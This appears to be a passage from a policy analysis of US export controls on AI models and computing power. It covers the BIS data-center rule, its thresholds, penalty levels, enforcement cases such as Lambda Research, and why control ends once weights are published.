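The Treasury Department's outbound investment program shows that a government can penalize a failure to report even when the underlying act was probably allowed. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) describes a $200,000 penalty against Amidi, whose subsidiary had invested about $92,000 in a Chinese robotics company without notifying Treasury. Treasury found the investment through its own monitoring. This matters for models because a notification rule is weak if the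 regulator learns only what companies choose to report.

Companies may also fear the consequences of reporting a flaw. In June, Amazon's warning about one jailbreak led to the shutdown of both products, which gives other developers a reason to investigate slowly or describe a failure as minor. A rule would probably produce more honest reports if it gave companies that reported promptly a fixed period to repair the flaw before BIS imposed a restriction.

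The rule also needs a sensible limit on which modifications require a notice. If every fine-tune required one, BIS would receive a great many reports about customer-service bots. Requiring notice only when a modifier removes safeguards, or when a model's score on dangerous tasks rises sharply, would produce fewer and more useful reports. The second trigger works only if the modifier tests the model on those tasks.

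### Controlling computing power: the November 2026 rule

The data-center rule, section 744.24, controls the chips needed to train or alter a model. It requires a license when a party knows that such chips are going to a data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes Russia and Iran.

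The threshold is measured by the processing score in ECCN 3A090 (speed multiplied by bits per operation), added up over all the chips. National Law Review (2026) estimates that 334 Nvidia B200 chips together exceed it, as do five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks.

That is low enough to hinder the training of a new frontier model but far too high to stop most fine-tuning. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million units equal 750,000 trillion operations per second. A training job that achieves 40 percent of this peak performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The earlier example of fine-tuning a trillion-weight model, at 6 × 10²¹ operations, would take

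6 × 10²¹ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) = 20,000 seconds

or less than six hours. A lab could make hundreds of derived models a year without reaching the threshold.

BIS combines totals only for linked data centers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100 chips from each of five unrelated operators and have about 55 million units in total. If those operators had no other covered customers, no site would exceed 12 million. The company could not easily combine the chips for one very large training run, but it could fine-tune five models at once.

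#### Knowledge and the duty to ask

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a supplier cannot avoid knowledge by not asking. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data center's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge unless the supplier resolves the doubt, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

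According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will require one, and must keep a record of the warning. The operator may need that license even if it did not help import the chips. WilmerHale notes that data centers run by American companies are not exempt.

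These checks identify companies but not the models they work on. A Chinese company that fine-tunes an open model to predict crop yields uses up the allowance just as one that trains a model to write exploits does. The rule exempts computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. But the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or software, so a language model cannot qualify.

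#### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not say which existing prohibition such a license would lift. Even so, an operator that ignores the deadline may be unable to buy more chips.

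Applying for a license by February also carries a risk, because the application could give BIS evidence about an operator's earlier business. BIS now says that an older rule, section 744.23, already required a license when a covered company bought the chips or used more than half of a data center's computing power. National Law Review describes this as a retroactive prohibition going back to 2023, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS wants companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

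#### What the rule does not reach

Section 744.24 does not cover chips in American data centers, chips outside US jurisdiction, or computing below the threshold. It also does not cover a European lab that makes a dangerous fine-tune for itself, or the finished model, which the lab can send anywhere that other rules allow.

For hosted models, the location of the chips matters more than the model's safeguards or the customer's purpose. If a company in Singapore uses local chips to serve a model to customers in Shanghai, that computing would seem to count towards the 12 million units, but it does not count if the company serves the same customers from Virginia.

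The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider responses such as import restrictions and new chip-license requirements. Those threats could persuade governments to police their own data centers, but they would do little to prevent fine-tuning on a few dozen chips.

### Penalties and the closest enforcement case

BIS's *Penalties* sets out the maximum punishments under the Export Control Reform Act. A criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the usual inflation adjustment for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*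 (2026). BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which could hurt a developer with many foreign customers more than a fine would.

The fixed amount matters most for hosted models, because a single subscription is worth little. If BIS counted each foreign user as one violation, a thousand users would expose a developer to about $374 million in civil penalties. BIS has not said how it would count users or conversations, but the possibility of such large penalties helps explain why Anthropic chose to shut everyone out rather than guess who was foreign.

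BIS recently imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence, which supplied chip-design software and hardware to Chinese companies on the Entity List, and reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that BIS official David Peters called the current maximum penalties insufficient. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that pending legislation could raise the maximums and that government training and outreach for exporters has slowed. Small companies that fine-tune models are among those most likely to miss that guidance.

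No BIS penalty over model weights or access to a hosted model is widely known, which is unsurprising because the control on weights was never in force in practice and Anthropic obeyed the June letter. The closest case concerns ordinary software. In October 2026, Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). The fixed civil maximum for 66 violations would have been about $24.7 million.

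Lambda had supplied software and services to parties including Huawei's Japanese subsidiary. The software was EAR99, or Lambda believed it was, and that category would cover most general-purpose models. Lambda still needed a license because of who the customers were. It also kept sending updates after BIS added an existing customer to the Entity List. By the same reasoning, a developer that regularly sends improved weights to a foreign partner should check the partner before each delivery.

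BIS also treated the USB keys that unlocked Lambda's software as "access information", because they released the software to the customer. That reasoning would cover a decryption key for model weights, but it is a poor fit for a password to a hosted model, because the user never receives a copy of the model.

### Who is responsible downstream

A customer that receives a model's weights remains responsible under the EAR if it sends them on, ordinarily even if it has fine-tuned them first. A customer that fine-tunes through a hosted service does not receive the weights, so it has none to send on.

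A cloud company takes on some legal risk when it rents chips to customers who bring their own weights. Under the January 2025 rule, a provider risked aiding and abetting a violation if its customer unlawfully exported a model trained on its machines. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask these customers whether they planned to export the model. BIS has withdrawn that rule, but the EAR still forbid helping someone commit a violation. The provider's risk is small while most weights need no license, but it would grow quickly if BIS controlled them again.

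Resellers make it harder for the developer to know its users. Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose business customers may build it into products for others. Each company in the chain may assume that another has checked the customer. Selling through distributors in Japan and China did not protect Lambda, because the documents named the final customer. A developer should require resellers to pass on identity checks, safeguard settings and reports of misuse, and should keep the power to cut off a single end customer.

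Foreign subsidiaries get no general exemption. A US developer that sends weights to its own office in London has exported them, although it rarely needs a license at present. Under the data-center rule, a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered because of where its parent is headquartered. BIS fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers to listed companies within a foreign country, so a company can be liable for goods that have already crossed the border.

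#### Why control ends at publication

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. Giving a partner in Paris a private link to download a model's weights is therefore an export. Posting the same weights publicly generally takes them outside the EAR, so a public release can involve fewer export duties than sharing the model with one company.

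Someone who downloads open weights normally needs no permission from BIS to copy them, remove their refusals or send them abroad. The developer cannot cut off access by closing an account, or check logs to see how the model is used. License terms may forbid certain uses, but a breach is a private dispute, and the developer may never learn who has the file.

BIS could narrow the exclusion for published items, as it has for some encryption software, and make it illegal for Americans to distribute a particular model. But it could not recover copies already held abroad. To keep a model's weights from foreign users, the government has to act before the developer uploads them, while one company still controls their release.
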